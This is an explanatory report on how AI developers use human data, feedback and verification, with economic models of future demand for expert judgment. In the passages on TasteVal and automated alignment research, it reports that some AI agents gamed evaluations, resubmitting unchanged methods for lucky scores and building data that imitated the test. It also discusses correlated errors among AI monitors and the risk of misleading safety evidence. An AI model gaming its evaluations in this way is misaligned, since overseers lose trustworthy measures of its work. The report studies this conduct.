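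Rewriting can also remove things that a test of school knowledge would not detect. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes using a model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of low-rated German web text in the style of textbooks and blogs. Models trained on the rewrites did as well as models trained on better original text. But the rewrites were shorter, and the researchers think the model probably left out colloquial passages.

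*It's All Training* describes the most ambitious attempt to do without ordinary human text. Pleias trained small models on about 80 billion tokens of entirely synthetic text, built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its 600-million-parameter model scored 11 to 17 points higher than models with the same design and computing budget trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. It did considerably worse than a comparable Qwen model on tests of broad web knowledge, which Pleias attributes to its limited set of sources. The synthetic text still depended heavily on human work. Volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles and had marked most of them as vital, and Pleias trained its generators on examples from a leading language model, which was itself built from far more human text.

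### Problems with automatic checks, and learning by doing

Rewriting can only rearrange what someone has already recorded, but a model can also invent new problems, provided that a machine can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained only on synthetic geometry problems. Pleias used a simpler version for arithmetic, changing the numbers in about 3,000 templates and recomputing the solutions. In such fields, the supply of training material depends mainly on computing power. Villalobos and colleagues were less sure that the method would extend to ordinary prose, which is harder to check.

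Models can also learn from the results of their actions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a substantial increase in the share of software-engineering data and records of models using tools, and the DeepSeek-V4 team added similar data in midtraining. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably need to learn from interacting with the real world, including through experiments, to surpass human knowledge. Such learning still depends on people when it comes from conversations with users, although experiments can replace human writing altogether.

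### The dispute over model collapse

Some researchers doubt that models can safely learn from machine-written text. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each model trains on the output of the one before, later models lose information about the original human text, and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic. The researchers called this degradation *model collapse*.

Rare phrases can disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in a million, and each model generates the million documents used to train the next. Suppose also that each model uses the phrase, on average, as often as its training text does. There is a 37 percent chance that the first model's output won't contain the phrase, in which case no later model can learn it. By the fifth model, the chance that it has disappeared is 73 percent.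 Common phrases survive, so the text gradually becomes less varied.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the result depends on discarding the original data. If developers add each model's output to the human text instead of replacing it, every later model can still learn the rare phrase.

Later work mostly supports this reply. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues with scarce human text, models trained on a mix of that text and rewrites consistently outperformed the models that wrote the rewrites. This suggests that machine-written text does not always degrade the models trained on it. But the experiments cover only one generation, so they do not test what happens after ten.

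Synthetic data can also lose variety within one generation. Pleias found that a single large model kept producing questions with similar phrasing and format, even when its instructions varied. The company had to train a separate model to write the questions and choose the type, difficulty and style of each one at random. It also points out that Microsoft's Phi models went back to including web text in their training data after an early version relied mainly on synthetic textbooks.

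A developer that keeps its archive of human text can therefore avoid the kind of collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described. The archive does not help with future human writing, however, because new text now arrives mixed with machine output. The DeepSeek-V4 team filters out mass-produced, automatically generated text to reduce the risk of collapse. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to limit the amount of model-written text. This was sensible for a study of rewriting, but a commercial developer could not do the same for a model that has to know about 2026.

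### What machines cannot make up

*Recent events* are the clearest case of something a model can learn only from new reporting. *Motif 3* (2026) reports collecting training data through March 2026 and gives that month as its model's knowledge cutoff. Rewriting that data could not have added what happened in April. A system can look up the news while it answers, but someone must have reported it first, and Quartz notes that publishers now earn money when AI systems fetch their articles. An update can require very little new text. Pleias updated its collection with 130 documents on recent events, new AI research and the models themselves.

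*Private records* cannot come from a model either. A model can write a realistic patient file, but the file would not show how real patients responded to a new drug. Quartz mentions drone images, fitness-tracker logs and data from companies' equipment as material that was never on the public internet. Sensors produce much of this data automatically, and a company or hospital often controls the records, so the people they describe may not hold the bargaining power.

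*Tacit skill* is what a good midwife or machinist knows but has never put into words. Developers can pay experts to demonstrate it, or record them at work. The recording becomes part of the stock of training data, and developers can copy it without going back to the expert. A system that can practice safely and measure the results may not need demonstrations, just as AlphaZero needed no records of human games.

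Human data on *changing tastes* is harder to replace because the facts are about people. An archive that ends in 2023 becomes a steadily worse guide to what people find funny or polite, and extrapolating from it yields only guesses. A firm that sells to the public has to keep finding out what the public likes, but an AI system whose objective does not involve human preferences could let this information go out of date without doing worse at its objective.

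### Mostly a stock, with a small flow

To give models a general command of language and knowledge of the past, developers mainly need a stock of human writing, and they have already collected much of it. They can get more training data from this stock by repeating and rewriting the text, which doesn't require the original writers to be alive or well off. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, a developer could still train capable models on its archives, but the models' information about the world would become increasingly outdated.

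Preventing that takes a continuing flow of new writing and records. Machine output is a poor substitute, but a model needs only a small part of the flow. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, several times the size of any published training set. Most people write for reasons unrelated to AI, so developers usually benefit without doing anything for them. One account of an event can also often replace another. People have real leverage only if they can withhold something nobody else has recorded, as an investigative reporter or a laboratory with unpublished results can.

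## Human feedback and evaluation, and the machines that replace them

After pretraining, a model can continue a question with a good answer, a bad answer or more questions. Feedback trains it to produce the good answer. Each new model needs new feedback, so developers have worked hard to get it from machines.

### From comparisons to a reward

People struggle to give answers consistent marks out of ten, but they can usually say which of two answers they like better. Developers turn those choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

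P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. A 3-point lead would give it a 95 percent chance.

A *reward model* is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. Suppose that early in training it scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, which corresponds to a 0.73 chance that a rater will pick A. If the rater picks B, the training program raises B's score and lowers A's, in proportion to 0.73. If the rater picks A, the program moves the scores further apart, but only in proportion to 0.27, the chance that the rater would have picked B. After many thousands of these corrections, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

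The developer then trains the original model to write answers with high scores. The scores are reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people compared, so the developer also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score r by e^(r/β) and rescales. When the starting model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes A 88 percent of the time with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, it almost never writes B, although more than a quarter of raters would have chosen it. The formula also gives the same result whether 100 people each lean slightly toward A or 73 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B.

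OpenAI used this method in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 requests. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the reward model had to average out a good deal of disagreement even on everyday requests.

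### From ranking answers to writing rules and tests

Ranking is slow, and later in 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of it with a *constitution*, a short list of principles. For each of about 183,000 requests, a model read two answers and one of 16 principles, and picked the answer that better fitted the principle. These choices, known as *AI feedback*, trained a reward model as human choices would. People still made about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, while the principles covered harmlessness. The principles could be short because the model had already learned from human writing what words like "harmful" usually mean. AI feedback therefore uses existing human writing to do work that raters used to do.

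In mathematics and programming, a verifiable reward can replace the judge, and people work on building the tasks instead. For longer tasks, developers build a *reinforcement learning environment*, a workspace where a model can act and a program scores the result. It might contain a copy of a company's software with a broken feature, tools for editing the code, and tests that pass only when the feature works.

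Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, built eight such environments to measure how well models choose experiments in AI research. They estimate that each took about 30 hours to design and implement. Part of that work went into making sure that a high score required a real solution. An AI auditor checked every run for cheating, and people reviewed only the submissions it flagged. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also used machines to check for cheating when they had AI agents try to make small models safer. They excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent sessions. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data that imitated the test.

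Medicine, law and finance have few automatic checks, so experts write a rubric for each case. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct them for suggesting antacids first. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote about 48,600 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten for each. For PRBench, the data company Scale AI had 182 lawyers and finance professionals write 1,100 tasks and about 19,400 criteria. In both benchmarks, a model grades the responses against the experts' criteria.

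According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help curate health training data for its model Muse Spark. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark then scored 42.8 percent on the hardest part of HealthBench, which doctors had helped shape at another company. GPT-5.4 scored 40.1 percent. The lead is small, and Meta did not disclose its training methods or report results for a version trained without the physicians' help, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed to the score. Still, the case shows that in 2026 a company with plenty of computing power still wanted medical judgment from many people.

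### How many judgments one hour supports

These methods differ greatly in how much feedback or evaluation they get from an hour of human work. The table gives rough estimates. Most of the hours are assumptions: five minutes for each InstructGPT ranking, 100 hours to draft and revise the principles, one hour to write a math or coding problem, and two hours for a case with a rubric. The two rows for single tasks assume that a model in training attempts each task 16 times in each of ten rounds. Only the TasteVal hours are taken from the paper itself.

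| What people supply | Human hours | Machine judgments | Judgments per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings for InstructGPT | 2,750 | 256,000 answers scored | about 90 |
| Sixteen written principles | 100 | 183,000 comparisons | about 1,800 |
| One math or coding problem with an automatic check | 1 | 160 attempts scored | 160 |
| One medical or legal case with a rubric | 2 | 160 answers graded | 80 |
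| Eight research environments for TasteVal | 240 | about 950 runs scored | about 4 |

The assumed hours could easily be several times too high or too low, but principles would still yield far more judgments per hour of human time than research environments. A general principle applies to any number of answers, whereas each hard task needs its own check. As developers moved to harder work, they therefore got fewer judgments from each hour, although each judgment covered more. A single TasteVal run can use 40 hours of computing.

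All of these figures leave out reuse. A developer can run next year's model through the same environment with no further human work, until the task becomes too easy for the model or the answers leak. Program-generated problems, such as arithmetic with new numbers, need almost no human time each.

### How well machines judge

Machines already do well at classifying text where people mostly agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, compared two model judges with human annotators on 320 labels. Each judge matched the human labels about 82 percent of the time, and both did worst on the question where the two annotators also agreed least.

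Deciding which research is worth doing is much harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one to the other. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77 percent of the time.

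The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance, and no other model did clearly better than chance. More reasoning effort raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 percent but did not consistently help the other models. Whatever made models much better at mathematics has evidently not helped much with this task.

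The human figure also calls for caution. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgments they were strongly confident about, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Replying to readers of the *TASTE* announcement, one of the researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked it over. Good labels were also slow to produce. The stated schedule implies about 90 hours of researchers' time for 92 usable comparisons, whereas an InstructGPT contractor could produce several in a few minutes.

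Some of the models' errors look fixable. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the 60 percent come from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, well below chance. This suggests that the model consistently used a standard the researchers did not share. According to Baig and colleagues, one such standard was how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the models weighted too heavily even though they were instructed not to.

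TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring the results of the chosen experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts the same research problems and the same computing budget. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. If the best expert on a task needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

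On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Those tasks came with a fast, clear score that guided every choice. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two older models they tested lost half their efficiency or slightly more, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The strongest human experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. Neither people nor models submitted anything with a genuinely new component, so TasteVal cannot show who would be better at inventing one.

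Chen and colleagues tested agents on a longer stretch of the research process. The agents proposed training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then tested the methods and learned from the scores. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, also had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one fault, covering seven of the ten between them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' final method in one run achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement, while six researchers' methods averaged 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

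Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The more telling result seems to be that agents starting from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. At about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, a developer has little reason to pay for human suggestions of this kind.

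People chose the faults and built or selected the tests. Their choices mattered because agents that improved a model's score on only one test did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects that in safety research generally, people will keep deciding which measures are worth maximizing and why.

Evidence on whether models can choose good research questions is mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the opposite. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which AI agents wrote from the literature up to 2025, with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions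 a field would take, and worse at turning them into concrete approaches. The studies cover different fields and define success differently. Predicting what a field will work on next is also easier than choosing better questions, so *IdeaTaste* does not show that models choose good ones.

### Questions of fact and questions of want

These results leave open whether some judgments must stay human however good the models get. Many questions have answers that do not depend on who is judging, such as whether a proof is valid or whether two drugs interact badly. If a machine answers these questions more accurately than human raters, the developer can use the machine instead. Chess programs, for example, replaced grandmasters as the best judges of a move.

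A question about what someone wants is different. If a developer asks whether a user would like shorter answers, it is trying to learn her preference. A machine might predict her reply more reliably than a friend could, or even than she could herself a week in advance, but the prediction is correct only if it matches what she turns out to want. Checking it eventually requires asking her or watching what she does.

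This gives people a permanent role in principle, but perhaps a small one. Suppose a model predicts which of two answers users will prefer. To measure its accuracy to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs about 1,070 human comparisons from a random sample, whether the model makes a million predictions or a billion. Measuring it separately in 200 languages would take about 214,000 comparisons, which a few hundred raters could still make. The developer would have to repeat this as tastes and products changed.

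It could not safely use simulated people for the check itself. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. They recommend simulations for early screening and real participants for the final test. Better simulations might shrink that final test, but showing that they were better would still require comparing them with people.

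Most real ratings mix judgments of fact with preferences. A man with chest pain may rate a calm answer that he probably has indigestion higher than an alarming one that he should call an ambulance. His rating accurately reflects the tone he likes but is wrong about which answer will help him. A physician, or a sufficiently good model, should overrule him on the danger, but he should still decide how blunt the answer is and how much discomfort he would accept for an extra month of life.

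Developers now work hard to recruit experts, whose rarest knowledge is about facts. A better judge of facts could eventually replace them. People are harder to replace as a source of information about what they want, but a cardiologist has no more authority on that than any other patient. Ordinary users can supply this information, and developers often get it free from the way people use their products.

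Machines do not yet predict what people want well in every setting, even when they are excellent at facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but very poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, drawn partly from other users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result supports the point only loosely, because models can fall short for reasons other than misreading what a colleague wants. Neither source shows that machines are unable in principle to predict what people want.

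A harder problem for the distinction is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks. The TASTE researchers changed their scores after talking to a colleague, sometimes because they had misread a proposal and sometimes because they had been persuaded that a technique would work. A model could try to predict a person's first reaction, their view after an hour's discussion or their view after a year's experience. Someone has to decide which of these should count. More accurate prediction cannot settle that, because a model could predict all three correctly and they might still differ.

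### When raters cannot follow the work

Some outputs are already too long or difficult for any rater to assess. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes *scalable oversight* as the problem of rewarding the behavior people intend even when they cannot efficiently judge it.

Questions of fact can sometimes be settled without a human judge. A proof checker can accept a proof that no mathematician has read, and running an engine shows whether it works. But many tests of new oversight methods depend on knowing the right answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, much as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that, on one set of chat data, the agents closed 97 percent of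 the gap to a model trained on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers could calculate that figure because they had the correct labels, which they would not have for work that no one is able to assess.

Safety research is a worrying example, since errors could lead developers to release a dangerous system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading evidence that a system is safe, even without any of them trying to deceive anyone. Reading their work more closely may not prevent this. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled changes. Researchers who went through the records often misunderstood what had happened.

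Adding more machine judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each right 90 percent of the time and a majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. If all nine are copies of one model and fail on the same cases, the majority is wrong once in ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives good reasons to expect an error rate closer to one in ten, because AI agents share weights, training methods and data. Human researchers also share biases, so a human panel would not be fully independent either. Still, people who are worse judges on average could be worth keeping if they catch errors that every copy of the model misses.

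The same difficulty applies to questions about what people want. A town might have to choose between two flood-defense plans, each thousands of pages long. Residents could say how much they value safety, lower taxes and the view of the river, but they couldn't tell which plan would hold back the water. If a developer trained a planning system on their choice, it would mostly teach the system to write documents that residents like.

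It would be better to ask the residents to choose between the plans' likely results. Under one plan, the low streets flood about once in 50 years. The other costs twice as much and hides the river behind a wall. The residents would then judge only what they want, and a machine could supply the forecasts. But they would have to trust those forecasts. If the machine got the flood risk wrong, the residents could state their wishes perfectly and still get the plan they would have rejected with a correct forecast.

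## How long demand for human judgment could last

AI developers have automated many of the judgments they once paid people for, yet they spend more on human judgment every year. This growth could continue indefinitely if AI systems always need people to keep them up to date. It could also be temporary if developers are paying experts to record what they know so that machines can do the experts' work. Two economic models from February 2026 describe much the same activity, people checking and correcting AI, but have different outcomes for the people who do it.

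### A stock of judgment that wears out

Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation’s “last mile”* (2015) predicted that markets for new kinds of human piecework would keep appearing and disappearing as automation advanced, contrary to a common view that human data work is the last mile before full automation. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) formally model a similar idea in *No Last Mile*.

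Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims. Its staff write rubrics, audit decisions and work out what to do in odd cases, and the insurer can reuse the results on millions of later claims. In the model, these results are part of the capability stock, which loses value as circumstances change. A new version of the AI may make mistakes that the old tests miss, customers may start sending a new kind of claim, or a court may change which claims the insurer has to pay.

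Some workers in the model add to this stock, and the rest produce ordinary goods and services, which they do more productively when the stock is larger. In the long run, the share of workers who maintain the stock is

s* = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

- s* is a share of the workforce, not of national income.
- γ measures how much the stock matters: a 1 percent larger stock raises productivity by γ percent.
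- δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year.
- α is the share of output that goes to capital in ordinary production, so 1 − α is the share that goes to labor.
- r is the annual rate at which people discount future income.

When α is 0.36, r is 0.04, γ is 0.05 and δ is 0.165, the numerator is 0.00825 and the denominator is 0.13945, so the share is 5.9 percent, or about one worker in 17.

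The formula comes from comparing what a worker can earn in each kind of work:

1. A worker in ordinary production earns what she adds to output. If total output is Y and there are U such workers, that is (1 − α)Y/U.
2. A worker who maintains the stock adds η units to it each year. If the stock is k, each unit raises yearly output by γY/k. Because the unit wears out and people discount the future, it is worth γY/k divided by r + δ, and the worker earns η times that.
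3. Workers move between the two kinds of work until the pay is equal.
4. The stock stays constant when S maintenance workers replace exactly what wears out, so ηS = δk. Substituting this into the equal-pay condition gives S/U = γδ/((1 − α)(r + δ)), which is the formula in another form.

The worker's speed, η, cancels out of the share of workers who do maintenance. If better tools let each person do ten times as much maintenance, it still employs 5.9 percent of workers, and the economy ends up with ten times the stock. The share is above zero whenever any of the stock wears out, which is the result behind the paper's title.

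Ansari and colleagues estimated the share by drawing 200,000 random combinations of the four numbers from ranges they considered reasonable. The average share was 5.85 percent, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from 3.1 to 8.5 percent. The ranges for α and r are standard in economics. Those for γ (0.02 to 0.08) and δ (0.08 to 0.25) are assumptions, which Ansari and colleagues call deliberately conservative.

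Nearly all the uncertainty comes from γ. With the other numbers as above, varying δ across its whole range moves the share only from 5.0 to 6.3 percent, while varying γ across its range moves it from 2.5 to 9.1 percent. The 6 percent figure therefore mostly reflects a guess about how much human data raises productivity across the economy.

Three of the four people who made that guess work at micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, so they have an interest in the answer. Ansari is its founder and chief executive, and the other two are its chief economist and a member of its technical staff. The fourth, Liu Zhang, is at Harvard. Their paper mentions "our platform data" as a possible source for later tests. A month earlier, Ansari had published a similar figure, 5 percent, on other grounds. *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* (Ansari, 2026) assumes that a quarter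 of working time would go to actual work rather than communication, and that people would do a fifth of that work in a form AI could learn from. The algebra in the joint paper is correct, but micro1's interest is a reason to want γ and δ measured by someone who does not sell this work.

### If machines share the upkeep

*No Last Mile* assumes that only people can add to the stock. In its model, AI makes other workers more productive but never writes a test, grades an answer or notices that a rubric is out of date. In practice, AI models already do some of each, so the extension below, which is original to this report, drops that assumption. Suppose AI renews a fraction β of the stock each year at no cost. People then have to replace only δ − β of it, so δ becomes δ − β throughout the formula.

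| Renewed by AI each year (β) | Left for people (δ − β) | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 16% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 16.5% | 0 | 0 |

The human share falls slowly at first because two effects nearly cancel. As machines take over some of the upkeep, people have less to replace, but what they add lasts longer and is worth more, so building a larger stock is worthwhile. Machines can take over almost half the upkeep and reduce the human share by less than a percentage point. Most of the decline comes when machines can do nearly all the upkeep.

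If β started at 1 percent and doubled every year, the formula's long-run share would still be 5.0 percent after three years. A year later it would be 0.9 percent, and a year after that machines could maintain the stock without human help. Several years of steady demand for human judgment would therefore be weak evidence that demand will last.

The outcome also depends on how machine upkeep grows. The table assumes that AI renews a fixed percentage of the stock, as it might if it repaired old tests by consulting the others. If AI instead adds a fixed amount each year, developers can increase that amount by buying more computing power. The human share falls in a straight line as the amount grows, and reaches zero once machines add as much as about 6.3 percent of the workforce could.

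Whether β can ever reach δ depends on why the stock wears out. When a new model breaks old tests, another model can often write new ones, and a system that monitors its own failures can detect a new kind of insurance claim. Ansari and colleagues also count changes in organizational or legal requirements as causes of wear. These changes depend partly on what people want, which machines can predict but only people can confirm. If such changes caused a tenth of the wear and only people could deal with them, the long-run share would be about 2.2 percent.

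### Cheap work and expensive checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare two costs for each task and expect human checking to become the main limit on what an economy can safely do with AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people do.)

The cost of automating a task equals the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. If computing power grows tenfold, the cost falls by nine tenths. The cost of verification does not depend on computing power. It equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time before mistakes show up, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good investment. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee the result,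 although experts who work faster also charge more. An expert who is twice as fast but charges three times as much makes checking 50 percent more expensive.

As the cost of automating tasks falls and the cost of checking the results does not, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for those tasks and skip the checking, rather than leave them to people.

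An example with invented numbers shows why. Checking a piece of AI work costs $60 and catches every serious error. Without the check, there is a 2 percent chance of an error that does $5,000 of damage. The firm would bear $1,000 of that, and its customers or the public would bear the rest. Skipping the check costs the firm $20 in expected losses, so it saves $40 on average. The expected loss to everyone, including the firm, is $100, or $40 more than the check costs. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, it would hire the checker.

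Demand for human verification therefore depends on both how good the machines are and who bears the cost of mistakes, so Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability and public investment in ways to check AI. Their argument also implies that even if only people could do some kinds of checking, there might be no one willing to pay them for it.

A firm can also have a second AI check the first, at a cost that falls as computing gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues think this produces false confidence, because similar AIs miss the same errors. Their model includes a penalty for correlated mistakes, which they assume is much greater than 1 but do not measure. Whether human verification remains the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how accurate machine judges become and how much their mistakes differ from those of the systems they check.

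The model's conclusion that verification needs people also follows partly from how it defines verification. Once a kind of checking becomes measurable, as when an automatic test can do it, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, which machines can do. They count only the remaining checking as verification. The model does not determine how much will remain, though they describe the amount as shrinking.

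### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues also think people who check AI gradually destroy their own position. When a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI drafted, the correction shows the AI's owner what a good contract looks like. The lawyer's knowledge becomes data the owner can copy, and the next model needs less correction. Catalini and colleagues call this the *Codifier's Curse*.

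Experts might do better as a group if they all refused to sell their judgment as training data, but each has a reason to sell. For example, ten radiologists might each earn an extra $20,000 a year because nobody else can read a rare kind of scan. A developer then offers $50,000 to whichever one of them will label its collection of these scans. If all ten refuse, they keep their extra income. If one accepts, all ten may soon lose it, and the other nine get nothing. A radiologist who expects a colleague to accept should therefore try to accept first.

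Ansari and colleagues describe this same activity, in which people turn their judgment into a reusable stock. In *No Last Mile*, the stock makes workers elsewhere more productive, and people do the work of maintaining it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, it lowers the cost of automating the experts' own work. The same records can have both effects. A radiologist's labels may help a hospital treat more patients and also reduce its need for radiologists. The balance depends on how quickly the labels go out of date compared with how quickly machines learn to update them.

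AI may also reduce the supply of new experts. In the model, people need both study and practice to gain expertise. Junior lawyers and programmers used to get that practice from paid routine work. If AI does that work more cheaply, employers have little reason to hire juniors, and fewer people learn enough to check what AI produces. Catalini and colleagues call this the *Missing Junior Loop*. If 5 percent of experienced verifiers retired each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 14 years.

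Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. Using Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours over the first two years, and they could rule out changes larger than about 2 percent. The results are compatible because a fall in entry-level hiring can leave a profession's average earnings almost unchanged. Neither study followed young workers for long enough to show whether fewer of them became experts.

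People can train for a profession without being employed to do its routine work. Pilots already practice in simulators, and Catalini and colleagues hope that AI will provide good simulations for many other professions. But someone would have to pay for this practice, whereas a junior employee's work used to cover part of the cost of training. If nobody paid, the remaining verifiers might earn more for a time because they would be scarce. Higher pay would help a small and aging group, and it would give developers a stronger reason to automate their work.

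### A ceiling on what judgment can earn

Even if people keep working as verifiers, the price of computing may limit their pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of that power keeps growing. In that economy, no employer will pay a person more than the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a machine could review a contract using $40 of computing, a lawyer could charge at most about $40 for an equally good review.

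This ceiling need not fall to zero, because computing power has other uses. A lawyer who does the review frees $40 of computing power for something else. In Restrepo's model, wages end up equal to the value of the computing power that workers save, or at some level below it for work that people still do alone. Wages stop rising with the rest of the economy, so labor's share of income tends toward zero. That share can be no larger than human work's share of total computing power, with people and machines counted in the same units. Labor gets at most half of all income if machines have as much computing power as it would take to replicate every worker, and at most 1 percent if they have 99 times as much.

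Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce as they did before, so they would stay only if they earned at least as much. The proof covers workers as a whole, so some could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers had to compete with machine businesses for land or energy, they might not be able to produce as they did before.

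Restrepo and Catalini and colleagues disagree about whether demand for human checking will last. If the economy cannot grow without more checking, the price of checking will rise until automating it is worth almost any amount of computing. Restrepo therefore predicts that machines will take over the work that is holding growth back. Catalini and colleagues reply that adding machine labor without human verification produces output that only looks valuable, so people will still be needed to direct that labor and take responsibility for it.

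The reply works only if some part of verification is impossible to replicate, however much is spent. That seems wrong for matters of fact, since a machine could in principle repeat whatever tests a human expert performs. It is more plausible for legal responsibility, which a society can reserve for people regardless of what machines can do, as it already does with jury service. In that case the demand would come from a rule and would last as long as the rule did.

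Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His conclusion is unlikely to please a company trying to reassure workers, but readers should probably know about his connection as well as micro1's.

His account of the transition also affects how to interpret high pay for experts today. If better algorithms, rather than more computing power, determine when machines can do each job, a skill can earn a large premium while it is the only way to get essential work done. The wage for that skill then drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that required it.

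### What developers pay for judgment now

Companies that recruit experts to train and test AI models have grown very fast. Mercor, one of the largest, recruits doctors, lawyers and scientists, among others. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Sacra's *micro1* estimates that micro1's rose from $125 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in October. The AI-training business of Handshake, originally a job site for graduates, grew from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Reuters reported that Surge AI, another rival, took in more than $1 billion in 2024.

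Together that is about $6 billion a year, though the figures are from different dates and leave out smaller companies and work that developers organize themselves. It is also gross revenue, which includes what the companies pay their contractors. Mercor pays out 60 to 70 percent, so on $3 billion of revenue its experts would get around $2 billion. If the other three companies pay out a similar share, contractors earn about $4 billion a year through all four.

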